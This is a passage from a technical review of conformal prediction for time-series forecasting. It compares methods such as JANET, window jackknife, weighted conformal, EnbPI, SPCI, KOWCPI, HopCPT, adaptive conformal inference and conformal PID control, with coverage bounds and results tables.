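The original method refits the forecaster for every candidate path, which would mean 10²⁴ refits with ten candidate values for each of 24 hours. The split version in *JANET* fits the forecaster once, on the first part of the series, and rotates only the calibration part. Each rotation gives one score, the K-th largest scaled error described earlier, and the quantile of the d scores sets the size of a box around the new forecast.

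With single-hour blocks, this is almost the same as ordinary split conformal prediction on overlapping paths. Suppose the calibration part has 1,000 values and the forecaster uses the last six values to predict a 24-step path. Of the 1,000 rotations, 971 use 30 consecutive values from the real record, and the other 29 use a stretch that crosses the join. Those 29 can shift the threshold's rank by at most 29 places in 1,000. They usually have larger errors, so they tend to widen the region.

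The simulations used an autoregression in which each value depends on the previous two, with coefficients 1.25 and −0.75, and 1,000 series per setting. The table gives coverage and average width for paths of 24 steps with no misses allowed. (JANET\* is the version with fixed scales.)

| Method | Target 90% | Target 80% | Target 70% | Width at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 88.3% | 83.4% | 78.8% | 10.94 |
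| Scheffé | 85.7% | 70.8% | 56.5% | 14.41 |
| Bootstrap | 87.3% | 79.7% | 71.2% | 11.66 |
| JANET\* | 87.9% | 79.3% | 71.2% | 11.40 |
| JANET | 88.6% | 80.3% | 71.4% | 11.76 |

The classical Scheffé region assumes normal errors. The Bonferroni intervals in this experiment could fall short of 90% coverage because they came from bootstrap estimates of the error size, not from conformal calibration.

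JANET matches the bootstrap and is close to its target coverage at 80% and 70%. At 90%, it falls slightly short for every combination of four path lengths, three values of K and both versions, with all 24 coverage figures between 87.6% and 89.9%. Each figure has a standard deviation of about one point, so chance would not put all of them below the target. The setting was also favorable, since the forecaster was an autoregression of the same order as the process that produced the data.

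A test on US real GDP used growth rates over 48 quarters to give an 80% region for the next four quarters. The Bonferroni region covered 83% of the test paths, Scheffé 63%, the bootstrap 78% and JANET 79%. There were only 100 windows, and they depended on one another. Even with 100 independent windows, the measured coverage would have a standard deviation of four points, so the results show that the Scheffé region is too small but are not precise enough to rank the other three.

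JANET's prediction regions for daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne from 1981 to 1990 were wider and less reliable when the series was not stationary. Coverage was 71% on the raw temperatures, against a target of 80%. It rose to 76% after the seasonal pattern was removed and 79% after the trend was removed as well, while the average width fell from 12.52 to 8.33. The decomposition used, STL, smooths with values from both sides of each date, so anyone who copies the approach has to compute it without the days to be forecast.

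### Leaving out a window

The methods so far either hold data back from training or, in the original rotation method, refit for every candidate. The jackknife uses all n cases for both training and calibration. It refits the forecaster n times, leaving out one case each time and using the error on that case as a score, then trains the final forecaster on all n cases. If the data are exchangeable and leaving out one case seldom changes the forecast much, coverage is approximately right.

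Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *Leave a Window Out*, show that the jackknife can fail badly on a simple series. Each Xₜ is a list of numbers, the sum of two neighbouring shocks ωₜ₋₁ + ωₜ, and the task is to predict the next value, Yₜ = ωₜ + ωₜ₊₁. The forecaster finds the two past cases whose X is most similar and averages their outcomes. When the lists are long, these are the neighbours t − 1 and t + 1, because each shares a shock with Xₜ. Between them, their outcomes contain ωₜ and ωₜ₊₁, the two shocks in Yₜ. Each number in the errors that the jackknife records then has variance 1.

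A real forecast has a neighbour on only one side, so its second most similar case is unrelated and its error has variance 2. The calibrated region is a ball with a radius too small by a factor of about √2, and it contains the outcome less often as the lists get longer.

The remedy is to leave out case k and the τ cases after it. Cases before k stay in because a real forecast also has data right up to its origin. In the example, this removes the neighbour after k, and the variance of the recorded errors rises to 2, the correct value. With τ = 0, the method is the ordinary jackknife.

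The proof uses the circle again. Add τ unseen cases after the new one and join the ends. If some sequence of this longer length has a distribution that rotation does not change, and the actual series looks like a stretch of it, then every case on the circle is in the same position as the new one, with τ missing cases after it. A moving average whose shocks last q steps fits into such a circle when τ is at least q. Coverage is then at least

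1 − α − 2√ν − (τ + 1)/n,

for a threshold raised by a small margin t, where ν is the probability that leaving out a random block of τ + 1 cases changes the score on the new case by more than t.

The square root again makes the guarantee weak. For the two-neighbour forecaster with n = 200 and τ = 5, t is zero and ν is 0.06, so the bound guarantees only 38% coverage at a 90% target. For mixing series, Jiang and colleagues prove that the coverage loss is at most 5√(ν + (2τ + 2)/n + 2β(τ)). Even with a perfectly stable forecaster and no dependence beyond five steps, this bound is below 10 percentage points only when n exceeds 30,000.

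In practice the method does much better. With 200 cases and lists of 50 numbers, Jiang and colleagues found that its coverage was close to 90% for all five forecasters they tried, including a random forest and a small neural network. The ordinary jackknife fell short for several. Split conformal prediction also covered about 90%, but its regions were clearly larger because it trained on half the data. On hourly traffic and ten-minute solar power data, with only 100 and 300 cases per forecasting problem and a window of 20, leaving out a window usually kept coverage near the target. The ordinary jackknife fell well below the target on the solar data with a nearest-neighbour forecaster.

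All of these were one-step forecasts. For 24-hour paths, the window would also have to include the 23 origins before case k, for the same reason that a chronological split of paths needs a gap. The method requires n refits, which is reasonable for 200 cases and a fast forecaster but not for a large neural network trained on years of hourly data.

### Bootstrap regions

Bootstrap methods estimate how large forecast errors could be by generating artificial series. Michael Wolf and Dan Wunderli's method (*Journal of Time Series Analysis*, 2015) refits the forecaster to each artificial series and records its errors on an artificial future path. As in *JANET*, a path's score is its K-th largest scaled error, but the scores come from artificial paths instead of the real record. A quantile of these scores sets the width of a box around the real forecast.

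The user can generate any number of artificial paths, so a short record does not make the region infinite. A 98% region from 1,000 hours is no harder to compute than a 90% one. But the region is only as good as the process that generated the artificial series. The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that coverage approaches the target as the record grows, and it does not bound the error in coverage for a given record.

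The method also takes a lot of computation. *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (English, 2021) applied it to temperatures and sunspot numbers with classical models and neural networks. Such models often have no formula for the standard deviation of a forecast error, so English had to devise a way to estimate it. Estimating it with a second bootstrap inside the first takes B² refits for each forecast, or a million if B is 1,000. In the GDP test, which used a model that is quick to fit, the bootstrap took 91 minutes and JANET took 7.

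Wang and Politis (2021), in *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series*, do not choose a forecasting model but assume that the series is a smooth increasing function of a stationary normal process. Their procedure transforms each value to a normal one and removes the correlations, which leaves approximately independent numbers. It resamples these and reverses the steps to create artificial series and futures. To forecast a path, it treats each stretch of H successive values as one vector and forecasts the vector that starts at the next step. The guarantee is again asymptotic, but the coverage holds given the observed past, which is a stronger property than marginal coverage.

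They tested the method on daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Tesla and GameStop shares from 2018 to August 2021, using non-overlapping test paths of two, three and five days. Coverage rose towards the 95% target as the method used more history, but stayed below it. Coverage from a bootstrap based on a GARCH volatility model also stayed below the target. The two methods performed about equally on two- and three-day paths, and the GARCH bootstrap did better on five-day paths.

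Wang and Politis attribute that difference to a less efficient choice of settings in their own method. The assumption itself may matter more. Daily returns are nearly uncorrelated, but large moves follow large moves. If an increasing function of a normal process has no correlation over time, the underlying process has none either. Uncorrelated values of a normal process are independent, so the model cannot represent uncorrelated returns whose volatility clusters, whatever settings the user chooses.

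## Weighting past errors

A sliding window counts an error in full until it leaves the window and then ignores it. Weights make this change gradual. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration score a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and give the unseen score of the new case a weight of 1. Dividing by the total gives

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₘ + 1).

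The weighted rule puts probability w̃ᵢ on score i and the remaining probability, which is the new case's share, on infinity. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of this distribution. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. For time series, Barber and colleagues use weights that shrink with age, wᵢ = ρ^age, with ρ = 0.99.

### How many errors the weights use

Over a long hourly record, the weights 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on add up to 99. With the new case the total is 100, so infinity gets 1%. The latest 69 hours hold half of the weight and the latest 230 hold 90%. The effective number of scores is

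(w₁ + … + wₘ + 1)² / (w₁² + … + wₘ² + 1),

which is 199 here, or (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) for any ρ and a long record. A year of 8,760 hourly errors therefore counts as about 199. If the errors are independent, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 0.3 points for equal weights. With ρ = 0.95, only 39 errors count.

The share of the weight on infinity also limits how fast the weights can fall. A finite interval requires ρ > 1 − α, so with ρ = 0.99 a 99% interval is infinite however long the record is. The weighted quantile in the review by Stocker and colleagues leaves out this share, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies. For a 90% interval with ρ = 0.99 and a long record, the omission lowers the threshold from the 90.9% quantile of the weighted scores to the 90% quantile.

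In the storm example, suppose a storm began 24 hours ago after a month of calm. With equal weights on the last 720 hours, the stormy hours hold 3% of the weight. The 90% interval is about ±176 megawatts and covers the load in a stormy hour with probability 34%. With ρ = 0.99, the stormy hours hold 21% of the weight, and the interval widens to about ±323 megawatts, which raises the coverage to 58%. The intervals stay too wide for several days after the storm ends.

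### The swap bound

Let S be the list of all m + 1 scores, with the new one last, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new case and case i trade places. Barber and colleagues prove that

P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ d(S, Sⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. The proof uses a random swap:

1. Draw a position K at random, choosing position i with probability w̃ᵢ, and swap the new score with the score at K.
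2. If the interval misses, the new score exceeds the threshold. It then also exceeds the weighted quantile of the swapped list, which is no higher than the threshold because an actual score has replaced infinity and no weight is larger than 1.
3. In any list, the positions whose scores exceed the list's own weighted 1 − α quantile hold at most a share α of the weight.
4. If swapping did not change the distribution of the list, K would be one of those positions with probability at most α. Each possible swap adds at most d(S, Sⁱ) to this probability, multiplied by its weight.

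If the scores are exchangeable, every distance is zero and coverage is at least 1 − α for any fixed weights. If, in addition, no two scores are equal, coverage is below 1 − α plus the share of the weight on infinity. For ρ = 0.99 and a 90% target, this upper bound is 91%.

The bound works well for slow drift. If the cases are independent and their distribution moves by at most ε in total variation per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, the bound is 2 percentage points, whereas equal weights on 1,000 scores give a bound of 10 points. After an abrupt change k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ, which is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

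A series can be far from exchangeable and still have a small swap distance. Barber and colleagues give the example of independent outcomes that equal 1 with probability slightly above one half at even times and slightly below at odd times. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, a test on a long record would detect the alternation almost with certainty, but a single swap is barely detectable, and the bound limits the loss of coverage to 4 percentage points.

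### Tests with fixed weights

Barber and colleagues tested the weights with linear regression and full conformal prediction, which refits the forecaster for every candidate value of the outcome. One version weighted only the errors, and another also gave recent cases more weight when fitting the regression. The second version has to swap the new case with a randomly chosen one before fitting, because its forecaster treats cases differently by date and trains on the calibration cases. Split conformal prediction does not need this step, since its forecaster trains on separate data.

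The simulated series had 2,000 cases. The real data were 3,444 half-hourly records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Each cell gives coverage (the target is 90%) and average width.

| Data | Equal weights | Weighted errors | Weighted errors and fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no change | 90.0%, 3.31 | 90.7%, 3.39 | 90.7%, 3.42 |
| Simulated, two abrupt changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
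| Simulated, steady drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |
| Electricity transfers | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |

Weighting the errors recovers most of the lost coverage by widening the intervals. Weighting the fit as well makes the forecaster more accurate, so its intervals are narrower than the unweighted ones in all three cases with drift or change. A user whose forecaster is out of date should therefore both refit it and reweight its errors.

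### When short-range dependence makes the bound useless

Barber and Pananjady object that the swap distance can be large in a time series, because a swap substantially changes the joint distribution when short-term dependence is strong. Suppose forecast errors follow a normal autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and the score is the absolute error. Neighbouring scores differ by less than 0.55 standard deviations 83% of the time. Swapping the new score with an old one puts unrelated scores next to each other, and such scores differ by that little only 51% of the time. The swap distance is therefore at least 0.31 for every old score, so with equal weights and a long record the bound cannot guarantee more than about 59% coverage.

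Actual coverage is much better. In simulations by Zhai and colleagues, coverage was 88.8% or more when the errors came from an autoregression with this coefficient. Decaying weights do not solve the problem, because recent scores have neighbours too. The switch coefficient avoids it by moving whole stretches of scores and deleting the ones at the joins.

The objection does not apply to a forecaster whose errors are independent, because the swap distance between the scores is then zero even if the distance between the raw series is large.

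### Why learned weights lose the guarantee

The proof requires K to be independent of the scores, which holds if the user fixes the weights in advance. If the weights depend on the data, K may tend to land on scores of a particular size, and step 4 fails. In an extreme example, the user gives weight 1 to the smallest 50 of 100 exchangeable calibration scores and weight 0 to the rest. For a 90% target, the threshold is then the 46th smallest score, and coverage is 46/101, or about 46%.

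Barber and colleagues note that the bound still holds for data-dependent weights if each distance compares the distributions conditional on those weights. In the extreme example, these distances are large even though the data are exchangeable. In practice, the user cannot compute these distances.

Forecasters can weight past errors by similarity and keep the guarantee if the similarity does not come from the calibration data. For forecasts of county votes in the 2020 US presidential election, Barber and colleagues weighted counties by how similar their 2016 population figures were, and chose how quickly the weights decayed to give an effective sample size of 100. A load forecaster could give more weight to errors from the same season in earlier years, because the calendar is known in advance.

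### EnbPI and SPCI

Chen Xu and Yao Xie proposed EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals) in *Conformal prediction for time series* (2020). It weights recent errors equally, but obtains them without setting aside a calibration block:

1. Draw bootstrap samples of the training data and fit a model to each.
2. Forecast each training case with only the models whose samples did not include it, and record the signed error.
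3. Form the interval for a new case by adding a low and a high quantile of the recorded errors to the ensemble's forecast. The two quantiles leave out a total share α, divided between the tails so that the interval is as short as possible.
4. As outcomes arrive, add the new errors and drop the oldest, without refitting the models.

With serial dependence, the recorded errors can be too small, as with the ordinary jackknife, because the samples that exclude a case can still contain its neighbours. The models also become outdated. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) notes that a short window of errors can then preserve coverage but widens the intervals.

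The guarantee for EnbPI is asymptotic and assumes that the noise is stationary and strongly mixing and that the forecaster converges to the true relationship. Auer, Gauch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Time Series with Modern Hopfield Networks*, restate a version for independent noise, in which the coverage error is at most

12√(log(16T)/T) + 4(L + 1)(δ^(2/3) + δ).

Here T is the number of errors, L limits how steeply the noise distribution function can rise, and δ measures the forecaster's estimation error. Even with a perfect forecaster, this is below 10 percentage points only when T exceeds about 217,000. A slightly modified version of EnbPI also has a finite-sample guarantee of 1 − 2α, but only for exchangeable data.

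EnbPI takes its quantiles from all recorded errors, whatever the latest ones were. If errors are dependent, the quantile of the next error changes with recent errors. In the storm example, the correct 90% interval during a storm is about ±654 megawatts, but the quantile over all hours is 181 megawatts.

*Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) introduces SPCI, which instead predicts the quantile of the next error from the last few errors. It does this with a quantile random forest, refitted at every step. The forest is also a weighting method, because it gives more weight to past errors whose preceding errors resemble the most recent ones. Coverage is correct only if the predicted quantiles approach the true ones, so SPCI needs enough past errors for the forest to learn the pattern.

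### KOWCPI

Lee, Xu and Xie (2024), in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction*, replace the forest with explicit weights. Their method, KOWCPI, compares the last w errors with every earlier run of w errors and uses a kernel to give more weight to the closer runs. It then adjusts the weights so that the weighted average of the earlier runs equals the current run. Without this adjustment, when the current errors are unusually large, most of the weight would go to runs with smaller errors, and the interval would be too narrow. KOWCPI builds the interval from quantiles of the errors that followed each earlier run, using the adjusted weights.

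The guarantee assumes stationary errors whose mixing coefficients fall faster than the inverse square of the lag. Coverage given the current conditions then approaches 1 − α, but slowly. At the best kernel width, the main error term shrinks like n^(−2/(w+4)), where n is the number of runs. If w is 10, halving this term takes 128 times as much data. The theorem is about coverage given the forecaster's inputs, but the method estimates the distribution of the next error given only recent errors. The two agree only if the inputs carry no further information about the next error, such as a storm warning.

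The main test used random forests with ten trees on three series. Each cell gives coverage, with a 90% target, and average width.

| Method | Electricity | Wind speed | Solar radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 87%, 0.30 | 86%, 8.20 | 89%, 142.0 |
| EnbPI | 93%, 0.36 | 92%, 5.25 | 87%, 106.0 |
| SPCI | 90%, 0.29 | 94%, 2.61 | 92%, 84.2 |
| Kernel weights, no adjustment | 89%, 0.31 | 95%, 3.58 | 41%, 20.1 |
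| KOWCPI | 90%, 0.22 | 91%, 2.41 | 90%, 48.8 |

KOWCPI has the narrowest intervals among the methods that come near the target, and the kernel weights without the adjustment fail badly on the solar data. The wind data span only one week at 15-minute intervals, and a fifth of them is about 134 readings. Coverage measured on that many readings has a standard deviation of at least 2.6 percentage points, so differences between 91% and 94% mean little.

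Any method that narrows its intervals at night has a large advantage on solar data, because radiation is then zero, while a fixed-width interval is as wide at midnight as at noon. If half the hours are dark and forecast perfectly, and daytime errors are normal with constant spread, calibrating day and night separately narrows the average interval by 36%. KOWCPI's intervals were 66% narrower than those of split conformal prediction, so night alone probably does not explain the whole gain, but the comparison did not include a simple calibration by hour of the day.

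### HopCPT

HopCPT, Auer and colleagues' method, gives more weight to errors made under similar conditions, however long ago they occurred. It uses a Hopfield network, which stores past patterns and retrieves those that most resemble a query. A small neural network encodes the forecaster's inputs at each time step, and the similarity between the current code and each stored one determines the weight on the corresponding error. In training, the network learns to predict each absolute error as a weighted average of the others. To make an interval, HopCPT samples past signed errors with these weights as probabilities and adds the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the sample to the forecast.

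The theory assumes that the record divides into regimes, such as sunny, cloudy and dark hours, and that the inputs identify the current one. Within a regime, the noise must be independent and identically distributed. The EnbPI bound then applies with T replaced by the number of errors in the regime, which makes it even looser. The theorem also treats weights as zero or one, whereas the weights used in practice vary continuously.

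Auer and colleagues compared HopCPT with fixed weights and other methods on 13 combinations of data and forecaster. The table shows five of these combinations, again with average width and coverage against a 90% target. The neural network is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and was trained on all the series in a dataset.

| Data and forecaster | Split conformal | Fixed weights | EnbPI | SPCI | HopCPT |
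|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, random forest | 90.4%, 174.6 | 89.8%, 166.6 | 86.9%, 131.1 | 91.2%, 103.1 | 92.9%, 39.0 |
| Solar, neural network | 90.7%, 33.0 | 89.9%, 28.2 | 88.2%, 24.6 | 91.4%, 27.8 | 90.1%, 17.9 |
| Air quality, neural network | 90.4%, 63.0 | 89.8%, 62.4 | 87.5%, 58.1 | 91.0%, 62.2 | 89.8%, 62.7 |
| Sap flow in trees, neural network | 85.8%, 817 | 90.0%, 990 | 88.1%, 768 | 90.4%, 628 | 90.4%, 594 |
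| River flow, neural network | 90.9%, 2.08 | 90.0%, 1.94 | 84.6%, 1.55 | 92.7%, 1.58 | 90.1%, 1.39 |

Fixed weights had the steadiest coverage, between 88.5% and 90.0% in all 13 combinations, but their intervals were seldom much narrower than those of split conformal prediction. On the sap-flow data with linear regression, where the errors had a trend, split conformal prediction covered only 54% and fixed weights 88.5%. EnbPI fell short of the target coverage in every combination, though Auer and colleagues used only its window of recent errors, without its ensemble.

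HopCPT's large advantage on the solar data is partly due to a poor forecaster. Split conformal prediction with the neural network gave narrower intervals (33.0) than HopCPT with the random forest (39.0). HopCPT gave no improvement on the air quality data, where the neural network's errors apparently had little structure.

Narrower intervals can also make misses cluster in time. For boosted-tree forecasts of sap flow, Auer and colleagues measured how far coverage fell below 90% in windows of 50 steps, counting windows above the target as zero. The average shortfall was 8.6 percentage points for HopCPT and 5.6 for fixed weights.

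The learned methods also take longer to compute. On three years of solar data, fixed weights took under 45 minutes, HopCPT took about five hours, and a version of SPCI that Auer and colleagues had simplified for large datasets took five to ten days. The KOWCPI tests did not include HopCPT, so neither paper shows which of the two methods is better.

### Weights for whole paths

For a region that covers a whole path, the user can apply the same weights to one score per path. However, a single series provides few paths, and the weights quickly discount the older ones. The earlier example of 1,000 held-out hours contains 41 separate 24-hour paths. A decay of 0.99 per hour is 0.786 per day, so the weights of the daily paths add up to at most 3.7, however long the record is. A finite 90% region needs a sum of at least 9, so the region is infinite.

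The decay factor per path must therefore be above 0.9. At 0.95, the 41 paths are equivalent to about 31 equally weighted paths, and 5.7% of the weight is on infinity. That leaves at most 4.3% for scores above a 90% threshold. Each of the latest five paths has more weight than that, so if one of them has the largest score, that score is the threshold.

Starting a path at every hour gives 977 scores, and a decay of 0.99 per hour then gives a finite region. But the weights effectively use about 199 hours, which contain only eight separate days. The swap bound allows zero coverage in the pure noise example, where a path's score is its largest error. Neighbouring scores are equal 92% of the time in that example, and a swap breaks this pattern, so the distance is at least 0.92 for almost every past path.

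Weighting the errors at each horizon separately, as *conformalForecast* does, does not guarantee coverage of the whole path. With a Bonferroni correction for 24 horizons, the intervals are finite only if the weights' decay factor is above 0.9958 per step. Learned weights are also limited by the shortage of paths, which can produce very large regions, as it did for TRACK.

Fixed weights suit collections of independent sequences better. A hospital whose patient population changes slowly over the years can give each patient's path one score and weight the scores by order of admission, with more weight on recent patients. The drift bound then applies directly to coverage of the whole path. With a decay of 0.99 per patient, 200 past patients give an effective sample size of about 152.

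## Adjusting the region after each outcome

Windows and weights choose which past errors to count, but they ignore whether the intervals already issued contained the outcomes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, computes the interval at step t with a working level αₜ in place of the target α. Once the outcome is known, the level changes:

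αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ > 0 is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss. If the level falls below 0, the interval is the whole real line, and if it rises above 1, the interval is empty.

### A bound for any sequence

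The guarantee takes three steps to prove:

1. A level below 0 gives an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so the next level is higher. A level above 1 gives an empty interval, which always misses, so the next level is lower. One update moves the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Let α′ be the level after T outcomes. Adding up the updates gives α′ = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).
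3. Rearranging, the average miss rate minus α equals (α₁ − α′)/(γT). By step 1, the gap is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

For α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the limit on the gap between the average miss rate and its target is 0.95/50, or 1.9 percentage points. For γ = 0.005, it is 18 points. The limit on excess misses is much tighter, because the level only has to fall from α₁ to −γ. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) gives it as (α + γ)/(γT), which is 0.3 points for γ = 0.05 and 2.1 points for γ = 0.005.

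The proof doesn't use probability, so it holds for drifting and dependent series, for a useless forecaster, and even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the interval.

### Everything or nothing

Long-run coverage guarantees nothing about the next forecast. The useless rule from the discussion of drift also has 90% long-run coverage, although it returns the whole real line nine times in ten and the empty set otherwise.

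Adaptive conformal inference can turn into this rule. With α = 0.1 and γ = 10, a success at level 0.1 raises the level to 1.1, so the next interval is empty and misses. The miss lowers the level to −7.9, and the next eight intervals are infinite, which brings the level back to 0.1. Yet the bound improves toward 1/T as γ grows.

No method can remove the objection entirely. Fang proves that if the distribution may shift without warning, any procedure with bounded intervals can have a miss probability arbitrarily close to 1 at the moment of the shift. The user issues the interval before seeing the outcome, and the shift can move the outcome far outside that interval.

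In practice, it helps to start from good scores, because the level then seldom has to move far. Gibbs and Candès tested this on stock market volatility, measured by the squared daily return. They forecast it with a GARCH model refitted on the last 1,250 trading days and divided each error by the forecast. With a fixed level, coverage over 500-day windows strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than it would if misses were independent. When they did not divide the errors by the forecast, the adaptive method's coverage varied much more.

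They also replayed the 2020 US election night, using about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone. Coverage with the fixed level dropped whenever the count reached a new time zone, while coverage with the adaptive level stayed near 90%.

### The step size

In the storm example, suppose the calibration set is a long record and the level is 0.1 when a storm begins. Coverage is then about 35%. With a small step of γ = 0.005, coverage recovers slowly, taking roughly 30 hours to reach 55%, and the average storm lasts only 48 hours. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to −0.035, and the interval stays infinite for at least the next seven hours.

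A large step γ also adds noise when the scores are stationary. If the calibration set is accurate, the coverage probability of a single interval then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and 4.7 for γ = 0.05.

Gibbs and Candès analyse this trade-off for a distribution that follows a hidden, changing state. Let D be the average change per step in the level that would give exactly the target miss rate. The mean squared gap between the actual miss probability and α is then at most

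L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2,

where L limits how steeply the miss probability changes with the level. The best γ is √(2D). With L = 1 and D = 0.0001, that is 0.014, and the bound allows a typical gap of 12 points. Unlike the long-run guarantee, this result does concern single forecasts, but it assumes that the scoring function and calibration set stay fixed and that the algorithm has run long enough to settle down.

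Since users do not know D, later methods choose the step size from the data. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* runs several step sizes in parallel and combines their intervals by expert aggregation. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), tunes the step size as outcomes arrive.

The step size γ also affects the guarantee over shorter stretches. Fang shows that in any window of k forecasts, the miss rate exceeds the target by at most (1 + γ(1 + α))/(γk). For a window of 500 forecasts and α = 0.1, this bound is 4.2 percentage points with γ = 0.05 and 40 points with γ = 0.005.

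### Conformal PID control

Adaptive conformal inference can only choose among past scores or return an infinite interval. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Emmanuel Candès and Ryan Tibshirani proposed in 2023 to move the threshold itself, with a method modelled on the controllers that engineers use to regulate machines. Conformal PID control adds three terms:

- **Proportional (P):** The threshold rises by η(1 − α) after a miss and falls by ηα after a success. With η = 10 megawatts and α = 0.1, these steps are 9 megawatts and 1 megawatt.
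- **Integral (I):** A correction depends on the accumulated excess of misses. It is small at first and grows without limit as the excess approaches a set boundary.
- **Derivative (D):** A separate model forecasts the next score.

If the scores stay below b and the threshold starts at zero, the P term alone keeps the average miss rate within (b + η)/(ηT) of the target, or about 10 percentage points for b = 1,000 megawatts, η = 10 and T = 1,000. The integral term gives a guarantee without a fixed limit on the scores. Researchers disagree about the D term. Li and Rodríguez (2025) left it out of the comparisons in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* because they hold that it breaks the guarantee. Wang and Hyndman prove that the integral term gives long-run coverage with any score forecast computed from past data, if the correction can outgrow the forecast's errors. A poor score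 forecast can still make the intervals wider and more erratic.

### Late outcomes and whole paths

The outcome of a forecast made h steps ahead is known only h steps later, so a run of misses can continue before the first one leads to an adjustment of the region. For conformal PID control, Wang and Hyndman show that this delay adds h/n to the bound on each tail's miss rate, where n is the number of evaluated forecasts. With h = 24 and n = 1,000, the delay adds 2.4 percentage points.

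*conformalForecast* lists no established long-run guarantee for adaptive conformal inference with delayed outcomes, but the proof above can be extended to this case with a small change. When the level falls below zero, up to h − 1 earlier intervals are still waiting for their outcomes. Misses among them can lower the level further, but never below −γh. The bound on excess misses becomes (α + γh)/(γn), which for h = 24, γ = 0.005 and n = 1,000 is 4.4 percentage points instead of 2.1. This bound holds only if the user issues infinite intervals whenever the level is negative. The proof fails for Wang and Hyndman's implementation because it replaces infinite interval bounds with the largest error so far.

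Adjusting each horizon separately gives long-run coverage at each horizon but does not control the share of paths covered in full. A user who needs whole paths covered can apply the update to one score per path, because the proof holds for any score. With one 24-hour path a day for a year and γ = 0.05, the share of missed paths exceeds a 10% target by at most 0.8 percentage points. However, the regions are often infinite. With 41 calibration paths, for example, two misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to 0.01, and the quantile rule gives an infinite region at any level below 1/42.

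### Using the dependence between horizons

Wang and Hyndman's method, AcMCP (autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction), is conformal PID control with a different D term. It calibrates the upper and lower ends of each interval separately, at 5% each, and shifts both by a forecast of the h-step error. That forecast averages the predictions of two models. One is a moving-average model of order h − 1, fitted to past h-step errors, and the other is a regression of the h-step error on the errors at shorter horizons from the same origin. Those shorter-horizon errors are also unknown when the forecast is made, so the regression uses predictions of them.

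The theory behind the method suggests that this forecast can add little. The newest known h-step error is h steps older than the one to be predicted, and a moving average of order h − 1 has no correlation at that lag, so its forecast is just its mean. The regression starts from predicted errors that have the same problem. The forecast therefore mainly corrects for the average error, which helps when the forecaster is biased. In a simulated autoregression, the intervals with and without the D term mostly overlapped.

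The D term did help on daily electricity demand in Victoria. Wang and Hyndman forecast up to seven days ahead, and AcMCP's intervals were on average 18.9% narrower than those of ordinary multi-step PID control at three days and 22.3% narrower at seven. The ordinary version used a general-purpose forecasting model for the D term, and the noise this model added may explain part of the difference.

Wang and Hyndman also compared AcMCP with an older method, delayed adaptive conformal inference. They tuned the older method's step size on the test data, which gives it an advantage. In the table, local coverage is the lowest coverage in any rolling window of the test period.

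| Data and horizon | Method | Coverage | Lowest local coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated autoregression, 3 steps | Tuned adaptive | 90.0% | 88.8% | 5.32 |
| Simulated autoregression, 3 steps | AcMCP | 90.0% | 88.8% | 4.86 |
| Electricity demand, 7 days | Tuned adaptive | 90.2% | 85.0% | 50.8 |
| Electricity demand, 7 days | AcMCP | 89.8% | 87.0% | 47.5 |
| Spending on eating out, 9 months | Tuned adaptive | 86.1% | 68.3% | 156 |
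| Spending on eating out, 9 months | AcMCP | 89.8% | 86.7% | 194 |

AcMCP maintained its coverage better on the spending data, but its intervals were 24% wider. The tuned method used step sizes 7 to 13 times the usual 0.005. Depending on the data and horizon, 12% to 89% of its intervals had at least one infinite end, which Wang and Hyndman had to clip.

However, steady local coverage is a doubtful measure of quality. In the simulated autoregression, AcMCP's one-step coverage over windows of 500 forecasts stayed between 89.4% and 90.8%. Coverage would have varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, if every interval had covered with probability exactly 90% and misses had been independent. Coverage from the fitted autoregression, which was the correct model, did vary much more. Feedback spaces the misses out evenly by changing the interval width after each miss, even when the misses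 carry no information.

### Correcting the centre of the interval

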